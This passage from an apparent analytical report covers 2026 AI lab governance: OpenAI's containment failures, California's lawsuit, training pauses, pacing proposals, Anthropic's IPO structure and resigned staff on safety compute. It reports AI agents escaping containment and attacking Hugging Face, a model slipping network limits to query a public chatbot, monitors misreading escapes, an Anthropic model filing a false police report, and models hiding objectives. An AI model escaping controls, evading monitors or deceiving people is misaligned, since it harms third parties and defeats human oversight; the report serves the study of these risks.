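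*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack triggered none of the law's disclosure or enforcement rules. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident mainly when it injures or kills someone, and much of the rest of the law concerns released models. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. In August the company, which had once opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing.

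OpenAI's proposal would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, including the Hugging Face attack. It would apparently not cover an escape that damaged only the developer's own systems, which also happened at OpenAI. Even so, OpenAI was asking for a duty that would make its own experiments slower and more expensive, and it was the first major lab to request changes to SB 53. But it had just suffered a public failure and had reason to expect new rules, so the request is weak evidence that it would have asked for such a duty without that pressure.

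### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its nonprofit foundation on 16 November. He brought the case under two general laws much older than SB 53, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as foreseeable, because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. OpenAI deliberately removes some protections from models during experiments. According to the complaint, the company overlooked signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

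Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public by describing its tests as strictly controlled and constantly supervised. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

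OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and correct such behaviour. He pointed to its technical reports, stronger safeguards and continuing cooperation with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He objected that the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

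A lawsuit filed four days earlier supports that last point. A group of nonprofits sued five AI developers under the same law on business practices. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) includes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. But similar failures at other labs do not rebut the charge that OpenAI described its own precautions inaccurately.

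Bonta blames the attack on a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. The allegation is so far untested, but if he can prove it with internal documents, they could be valuable evidence about commercial pressure. Such a culture could result from a rush to keep up with rivals or to satisfy investors.

Bonta is suing for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the total would be $400,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement separately. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to its practices. Such an order would bind OpenAI to precautions that its leadership could not later rewrite, unlike those in a safety framework.

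## August to December 2026: training pauses and calls to slow down

OpenAI had twice stopped training some of its most advanced models by the time California sued it over the attack on Hugging Face. These pauses are the best evidence so far of whether a lab with very high costs will interrupt its work for safety.

### The two-week pause

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Astra played no part in the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

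Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Many of these tasks require tools, which is one reason a model can do damage before release.

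After the two-week pause, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, along with many Astra experiments that did not yet meet a new security standard. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI also began to require monitoring of every training run and test in which a model used tools, for all models at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. Before the attack, it had not monitored all of them. Detectors check a model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unlike the pause commitment in the Preparedness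 Framework, this smaller one has a deadline and calls for stopping when staff are unsure.

### The September escape

Another model got around its network restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI was training it to answer research questions from an offline copy of the web, and its task was to identify the author of a blog post. The model found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot, but most of the answers didn't help. Zinner (2026) recounts in *What Would It Take to Restart?* that a monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and there was confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

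The model did no serious harm, but OpenAI's safety case, its written argument for why the experiment was safe, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. The company stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it would resume once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and made further attempts to break its own safeguards. The pause ended on 1 October.

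TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not resume the affected run and planned a new one with additional alignment work. The training had already penalised the escape correctly, so the penalty was evidently not enough. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) notes that this was the first escape OpenAI had reported since tightening its security in August, and concludes that the August measures were insufficient.

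OpenAI then tightened its containment. It now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet and uses its strongest models to attack the containment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that those models found further weaknesses, including new routes to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, use by OpenAI's own staff and release to customers, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Training stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet.

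According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. That is much faster than the two and a half hours it took in September, but part of that delay came from confusion about the decision itself, which the 35 seconds don't include. The automatic stop should help if the monitors detect an escape. Zinner reports that the monitors had underrated the seriousness of some earlier internet requests, because they sometimes treated a useless reply as a sign that the model had failed to get out.

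### Whether the framework required the pauses

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards while it develops a Critical model, and must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. The company concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical and confirmed this on 1 September. Kahn dates the two-week pause to late July. If that is right, OpenAI's executives chose to pause before the duties for Critical models applied. OpenAI said it paused because it "wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its standards.

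OpenAI came closer to keeping a promise when it kept some Astra experiments on hold after 7 August. It wrote a security standard for a model that might be Critical, stopped the work that did not meet it, and let the rest continue. The framework arguably required this, although "halt development" suggests a more complete stop.

OpenAI's wider pause looks like a choice that went somewhat beyond the rule. By September OpenAI had officially rated Astra as Critical, and the escape had shown that its containment was weaker than it had assumed, so it arguably had to stop work on any Critical model until it had repaired the containment. But it applied the pause to its most capable models as a group, not just to those it had rated Critical, and wrote in its incident report that it had "subsequently decided" to do so.

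OpenAI's leadership would have had the final say in any case. Zinner objects that the lab that lost control of a model also decides when it is safe to try again, and asks whether outside auditors will see the evidence before a restart. OpenAI's two conditions for restarting in September were sensible, but OpenAI alone decided when it had met them.

Still, OpenAI deserves some credit for rating Astra as Critical, because the rating triggered expensive duties. The company accepted at least some of them and did not publicly invoke its competitor clause to avoid them.

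OpenAI's safety rules are still unsettled. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). During the September pause, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that a lab should have to document its safety arguments before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. This would be stricter than periodic capability tests, since the lab would need a reason to believe each run was safe. But OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practice. The November safeguards may well be better than anything in the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI can change them just as easily.

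### Amodei's plan to slow development

In September, between OpenAI's two pauses becoming public, Anthropic's chief executive also called for slower progress. Amodei gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was that the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that a group of agents with similar motives and greater abilities could be catastrophic. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

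Amodei used "pacing" to mean deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He wrote that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. He was not reviving Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause, because the purpose of that pause was to wait for the safeguards on a particular model.

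His plan has three steps, and only the first binds Anthropic whatever anyone else does.

| Step | Who has to act | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each lab with access like an employee's | Each lab | Anthropic has committed to it and started; OpenAI has started a pilot |
| Labs in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Rival labs, with help from governments | Proposals, but no agreed limits |
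| Democracies coordinate with authoritarian governments | Governments | The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China |

Embedded evaluators can report incidents, examine how a lab trains its models and check whether it follows its safety practices, but they do not slow anything down by themselves. Labs have assessed their own progress, as the chemical companies in Responsible Care did, and embedded evaluators would address that weakness. They should also make later promises to slow down more credible, because rivals could find out whether a lab was keeping them.

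OpenAI announced its own version on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists OpenAI's assessors, who come from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and describes its rules on disputes, conflicts of interest and the publication of findings. Amodei hopes for this kind of imitation, which he calls a "race to the top". But OpenAI was also facing a Senate investigation, and the White House had encouraged similar steps, so Anthropic's example may not have been decisive.

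In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation should require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It should also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and govern the overall pace of development. These requirements depend on legislators, but Anthropic said it had taken first steps towards following them voluntarily and hoped to "formalize" those steps over time. It announced its six-week release delay the same month.

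Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He also wrote that the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Its refusal of the Pentagon's terms supports the claim about revenue. But in September he had presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage, so his support for it is weak evidence that Anthropic would accept a large disadvantage on its own.

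### Altman's response and other replies

Altman backed Amodei's call. At a staff meeting in September, after several resignations and public warnings from former researchers, he discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 23 September he told the council that OpenAI would slow down and that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, and called for global standards. The second escape had happened three days before the speech, and OpenAI disclosed it two days after.

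OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* made a broader slowdown depend on what others do. It described pacing as a combination of "collective action among frontier labs" and government intervention, and promised detailed proposals soon. A slowdown that waits for rivals resembles a competitor clause, although here the labs were asking for a rule that would bind everyone.

A joint slowdown also faces a legal obstacle, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, even with a good motive. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. Altman's support for Amodei has already helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit, according to TechSpot. The law does not prevent a lab from slowing down alone, and OpenAI briefly did so within days of Altman's discussion of a joint pause.

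Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, disagreed that slowing down was the answer. Zinner quotes him as saying that losing control of models is a problem "as simple as engineering" and that AI "needs to accelerate to be safe." Huang said that labs should hold back products they cannot control, spend far more on checking their work, and use outside auditors. He estimated that proper testing might increase the compute needed to develop a model tenfold. His argument for more verification is reasonable, but NVIDIA sells the chips, so it would gain from the extra testing and might lose sales in a long pause.

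Axios reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing or limiting some work, but "neither is stopping." By then, all the leading labs had signed a joint letter on pacing. "Pacing" can mean a delayed release, a slower training schedule or more testing, so a lab can support it without accepting any particular sacrifice.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It later said that pausing its most capable models had also hurt its competitive position. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI gave no figures for either. The only known figure is for the new monitoring, which has a compute overhead of about 20%.

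The theory section's invented lab pays $2 billion a month for compute, so an 11-day research pause would cost it at most about $0.7 billion in idle machines, and it would still earn its usual revenue. The three-month withdrawal, by contrast, could cost it $9 billion. Financial theory would therefore predict that even a heavily committed lab could afford what OpenAI did. This calculation leaves out falling behind rivals, which could be a much larger loss when AI is advancing quickly.

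In late September, OpenAI also scrapped the release of a new model because of safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). This is closer to what a lab would sacrifice under a pause commitment, because OpenAI had presumably expected to earn money from the model.

There is less evidence that OpenAI lost customers. In September it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, but Siddiqui reports that this was because existing customers' heavy use of Astra had left it short of compute. OpenAI had launched Astra less than two weeks after rating it Critical. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* expected customers to wait longer for new agents. OpenAI would lose sales from this delay only if customers switched to a competitor in the meantime.

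Investors did not obviously turn away either. In November, Gulf funds were reportedly discussing investing in OpenAI's next round, and Anthropic listed its shares. OpenAI delayed its own listing, which could be a sacrifice for a company that needs so much capital but could also make financial sense. It was under investigation and new escapes were still coming to light. OpenAI would have to explain the escapes to anyone buying its shares, and it might get a better price by waiting.

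The pauses are therefore evidence against the strongest version of the claim that capital has weakened safety promises, which is that a lab with OpenAI's bills can no longer afford to stop. OpenAI stopped valuable work twice, and the second time it went beyond what its framework clearly required. But the first pause lasted two weeks and the second 11 days, and both followed failures that had embarrassed the company or soon would. OpenAI also kept selling its existing products and signing new deals. A lab that will pause research for two weeks after an accident might still refuse to withdraw its best product for three months because of an ambiguous test result.

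### The proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as confidence in safety improved and human capabilities grew, and a developer that reached a limit would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further. This is an if-then commitment for the whole industry. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wanted the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but did not specify the threshold or what a lab must do to pass.

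The labs would need a common measure to tell when a model had reached a limit. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gives the N words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, its perplexity is

(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N).

Suppose the probabilities for four words are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. The measure is attractive because it changes gradually and, unlike many tests of ability, does not run out of hard questions. OpenAI published its scores over time to help establish the measure.

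However, a lab could stay within a perplexity limit while building more dangerous agents, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. The limit might push labs towards this kind of training, which OpenAI had paused for two weeks that summer. The other tests OpenAI suggested would partly address this problem, but the labs would have to agree on those too.

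## October and November 2026: Anthropic's prospectus and stock market listing

Anthropic filed its first prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors, on 26 October 2026. It amended the prospectus in November and listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November. Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a lab has to be more careful when it sells shares to the public than when it proposes limits for the whole industry, which carries little risk for the lab.

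The State of AI, a commentary site, points out that talk of catastrophe had long helped Anthropic stand out from its rivals, whereas the risk factors in a prospectus are legal statements of what management believes could go wrong. But a company is safer listing too many risks than too few, so a warning in a prospectus is weak evidence that Anthropic thinks the event likely. Because promising investors too much exposes a company to lawsuits, it is more informative to look at which safety promises Anthropic repeated to them and which it qualified.

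### What Anthropic told investors about risk

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that autonomous systems might "take harmful actions independently and at scale". Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it. Anthropic added that its models had become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

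Anthropic also told investors that the insurance industry as a whole might not be able to cover a catastrophic accident. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so most of the cost of such an accident would fall on other people. Even a shareholder who thinks carefully about risk therefore has a financial reason to accept more of it than the public would.

In the first amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic added a warning that it "may imminently meet" the RSP's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Buyers of the shares therefore had notice that the policy's delay clauses, which apply only above that threshold, might soon matter.

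The prospectus is more cautious about pacing than Amodei's essays. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it would host embedded evaluators unilaterally, but that the rest of the plan had to apply across the industry. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as describing a business that depends on AI helping to build better AI and would lose to its rivals without it. The speed limits in Amodei's second essay are compatible with such a business if they bind everyone, but if they bound only Anthropic, they would restrict what it has told investors it needs to do to compete.

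Mowshowitz complains more broadly that Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. That is probably to be expected in a document meant to sell shares. Still, it means investors who relied on the prospectus would have some reason to be surprised if Anthropic gave up a large lead on its own.

Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon, which arose from a promise it had kept, could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might put off buying or demand extra protection in their contracts. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks in the filing. Anthropic wrote that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that would "erode trust, harm society, and destabilize the geopolitical order."

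### The money raised and the money owed

Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. This broke the record of $75 billion that SpaceX set in June, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). The banks that handled the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares. This raised the total to $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders who sold shares, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic halka arz sürecinin tamamlandığını bildirdi* (2026).

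Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately to Google, NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC Partners. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

Five of the seven private buyers already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, and some of their money had already been promised conditionally. Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion if certain conditions were met, and its $10 billion share purchase reduces the remaining commitment to $10 billion. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares as its chips reached delivery and deployment milestones, and it has now paid $2.5 billion of that early. The two purchases turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing into cash. Under the theory that dependence on capital weakens safety commitments, this makes Anthropic more independent,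 because neither supplier can now withhold that money if Anthropic slows its plans.

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of about $1.3 billion, so it did not need the sale to cover large operating losses. Xinhua reports a net loss of $104 billion for the same period, but Mowshowitz explains that the $80 billion loss in the first half was an accounting effect. Some investors held notes that would convert into shares, and Anthropic had to record a loss on them as the company became more valuable.

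The money is mainly for compute, and three different figures for Anthropic's obligations have circulated. The lowest, $417 billion, covers only future leases, and Hoffman and colleagues took it from the October filing. Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion for all compute commitments, using a version in which Anthropic had not yet filled in the total. In the November amendment, Anthropic reported $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases combined, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

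That last figure includes contracts Anthropic signed after 30 September, which probably accounts for part of the gap. The stated commitment to Google's cloud, for example, rose by $6.8 billion within a week. The $895.4 billion is the most complete of the three figures, but the payments stretch over about two decades, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after 30 September. Anthropic may also be able to cancel some of the contracts, as it can with SpaceX.

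Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. According to Rijo, the company attributed this mainly to $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations. Short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. A lab that wants to be able to stop paying for compute during a pause would have to buy more of it on short-term contracts, and the extra cost would reduce its profits even in years when it never paused.

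### What a three-month delay would cost

These figures allow a rough estimate of whether Anthropic could afford to hold back a new model for three months. Mowshowitz found that it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. Adding the $117 billion gives $248 billion, ignoring any spending since the date of those accounts.

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion, 47% more than in the second. Suppose that revenue would grow by 47% again over the next three months, adding $7.9 billion, and that all of this growth depends on the new model. Suppose also that Anthropic saves nothing on compute or staff during the delay. The growth assumption is deliberately severe, since Anthropic has never added that much revenue in a quarter.

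| What happens during the three months | Revenue lost | Share of cash |
|---|---|---|
| Existing models sell as before, and the expected growth disappears | $7.9 billion | 3% |
| A quarter of existing revenue also goes to rivals | $12.2 billion | 5% |
| Anthropic withdraws every model | $24.9 billion | 10% |

Even the last case would not bankrupt the company. With no income, it would have to pay about $18 billion in contractual commitments, a quarter of the $70.7 billion, plus its running costs, which were about $15.5 billion in the third quarter, excluding the charges for donations. The total of about $33 billion is 13% of the cash, and it is too high because it counts some compute twice.

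Anthropic can therefore pay for a delay of this length without raising money. As with the hypothetical lab in the theory section, it is harder to say whether Anthropic's leaders would think the delay worth the cost.

The estimate also leaves out two larger losses. First, if customers who left never came back, Anthropic would lose their revenue for years. It is counting on future revenue to meet most of its $895.4 billion in commitments, since its $248 billion covers only about 28% of them. Second, because the company is worth more than $1 trillion, a 10% fall in its share price would cost shareholders over $100 billion on paper, far more than the company would lose in sales.

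### Five classes of shares

Anthropic separated voting rights from the claim on profits more thoroughly than most companies do. It has five classes of ordinary shares, described on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
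| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, through a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |

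The trust elects four of the board's seven directors, though one of those choices needs an additional approval. The general vote elects the other three. The Class F share carries more than half of that vote, so the founders normally decide those three elections. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic told prospective buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to shareholders.

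Outside investors lost some formal power in the listing. In early October, holders of voting preferred shares, the kind private companies typically sell to investors, still elected one director, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). Under the new charter, the founders' share controls that election as well. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, not counting the banks' extra shares, but neither votes on general matters. The seven private buyers also received only Class N shares.

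Suppliers have other ways to apply pressure. Zinner notes that their contracts with Anthropic set when it can draw on financing, which deliveries trigger payments and what happens if it fails to pay rent. Broadcom now supplies equipment to Anthropic, offers to finance its rent and owns about $1 billion of its shares. There is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to influence a decision about safety.

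The founders' control has two limits. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the Class A shareholders decide. That could matter in a dispute over safety, which might well divide the founders. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

Anthropic's directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). A buyer would need several years to replace the board, and the trust would still elect most of the directors. These arrangements in the prospectus protect the company from impatient shareholders even after most of its founders have gone.

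### A dispute over delaying a model

If Anthropic's executives wanted to release a model now and the trustees thought it needed three more months of tests, the trustees could not order a delay. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy, so they mostly act through the directors they choose.

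Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop company decisions, but this is true of some decisions at most. The trust's powers over Risk Reports under the RSP would help the trustees in some disputes over a release. But the board can rewrite the RSP, so these powers are less secure than the trust's power over board seats.

The trust's four directors could outvote the founders' three and tell management to wait. If those four refused, the trust could replace them. The trust has this majority only when its seats are filled. In early October, one of the four was vacant, which left three directors on each side. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei could have decided a tied vote on his own company's model.

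Anthropic's directors could also consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding on a delay. OpenAI's agreement with California forbids its directors to do this on questions of safety. However, the body that chooses Anthropic's board is more independent than the one that chooses OpenAI's.

If the board ordered a delay, the founders could not remove the trust's directors through the general vote, but they could try to dissolve the trust. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that this requires the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of shareholders with voting rights. Outside investors therefore cannot dissolve the trust alone, which is an improvement on the 2023 design, and any one co-founder can block the dissolution.

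Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thinks this protection could still fail. In a fight over whether to hold a model back for a couple of months, he told NPR, the founders and employees could "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz also concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both accounts suggest that the founders would need employees' votes as well as their own, so the trustees' decision would survive only if enough employees, many of them rich on paper since the listing, voted to keep the trust. Outsiders cannot check all the details because the trust agreement is not public.

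The founders might not have to go that far. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how OpenAI's board had full legal authority in November 2023 but gave way when the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic's founders could make a similar threat to the trust's directors, and the share classes would not weaken it.

The trustees' backgrounds also matter. At the listing, four of the five positions were filled, by a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist who advises the government. The physicist, Christopher Stubbs, joined in October (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz calls the trust a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. Trustees with these backgrounds are well able to resist a financier, but in a dispute over an ambiguous test they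 would have to rely heavily on the company's researchers or on outside reviewers.

Existing trustees choose new ones, but they must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, which includes Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls its board. The notice gives management a chance to object before an appointment, but no power to veto it.

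The structure is therefore much better at stopping shareholders from forcing a release than at making the founders accept a delay they oppose.

### Whether the listing adds pressure

At the opening ceremony, Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace training and release, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. He added, "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure." This promise is stronger than the RSP or the pacing plan in the prospectus because it does not depend on what rivals do, but it is also the hardest of the three to enforce because he named no threshold, test or deadline.

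Tallarita expects Anthropic's share price to fall if the company makes safety decisions that hurt its profits, and expects investors to press the company as a result. They cannot vote the founders out, but they can sell their shares. A lower price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by issuing shares, which it might have to do again because its commitments far exceed its cash. It would also reduce the wealth of the people who make the safety decisions. Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, so its charitable plans also benefit from a high price.

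Before the listing, Anthropic depended on a few very large investors, including the Gulf funds whose "soft power" had worried Amodei. A listed company can raise money from thousands of buyers, none of whom can hold up a funding round alone, and Anthropic has enough cash to wait if market conditions are poor. In Aghion and Bolton's terms, the founders raised a lot of money without giving up control, which poorer founders often cannot do.

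The listing probably made short delays easier and a long slowdown harder. Anthropic can pay for a delay of a few months from cash, and no investor can stop it. A slowdown of a year or two could reduce the growth it needs to pay for its data centres, and the damage would show in its share price every day. If Anthropic releases a model that it should have held back, its leaders will find it difficult to blame shareholders, because the founders' control leaves shareholders no power to force a release.

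The six-week release delay, which came within two weeks of the listing, was a small test of Amodei's promise. On the same severe assumptions about growth, the delay would cost Anthropic about $3.7 billion in revenue, equal to 1.5% of its cash.

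## 2024 to 2026: what staff who resigned said about money and safety

Outsiders can estimate what a delay would cost a lab but cannot see how the lab divides its chips and staff between safety and products. Some employees who could see this resigned and spoke about it publicly. Their most specific complaint is about a promise OpenAI made in July 2023.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

That month OpenAI announced Superalignment, a new team that would look for ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who already ran OpenAI's alignment research, would lead it. OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." Leike wrote that this was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

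OpenAI's promise to give a safety team 20% of its computing power is one of the few safety promises that contain a number. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing a person familiar with the team, that OpenAI never explained how it would count the 20%. The team might get 20% each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

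The pledge also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team would have received 20, or 5 a year if spread evenly over four years. If OpenAI used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use each year, the team's share of the company's compute would have fallen from 5% in the first year to about 0.6% in the fourth. The pledge would therefore have become easier to keep as OpenAI grew, whereas a promise to pause becomes more expensive as sales grow.

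Six people told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. It got a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but it lacked the compute for its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

Five of the six said the shortage got worse after November 2023. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and did not return to work after Altman was reinstated, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its compute. The sixth said the problem had existed from the start. Kahn reports no claim that an investor or a contract caused the refusals.

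### Leike, Sutskever and Schulman

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Sutskever made no complaint and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI under its leaders. A month later he co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said its business model would insulate safety from "short-term commercial pressures". He evidently thought such pressures were a danger, but did not say he had seen them at OpenAI. The new company raised $1 billion within three months.

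Leike wrote more bluntly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. Still, Fortune (2024) reported that he ended by telling his former colleagues he believed they could bring about the cultural change the company needed. He then joined Anthropic.

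Leike's account is the best testimony that commercial work displaced safety work at a lab, because he ran the team that was short of resources and others confirmed the shortage. It does not show why OpenAI put products first. Investors may have expected revenue, rivals may have been catching up, or OpenAI's leaders may have believed that releasing products was the best way to learn about safety.

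Altman and Brockman's public reply to Leike partly supports that last possibility. They thanked him, said that safety work had to keep up with each new model, and prioritised testing the models under development over theories about future ones. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members into other research groups. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, defended the move but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical.

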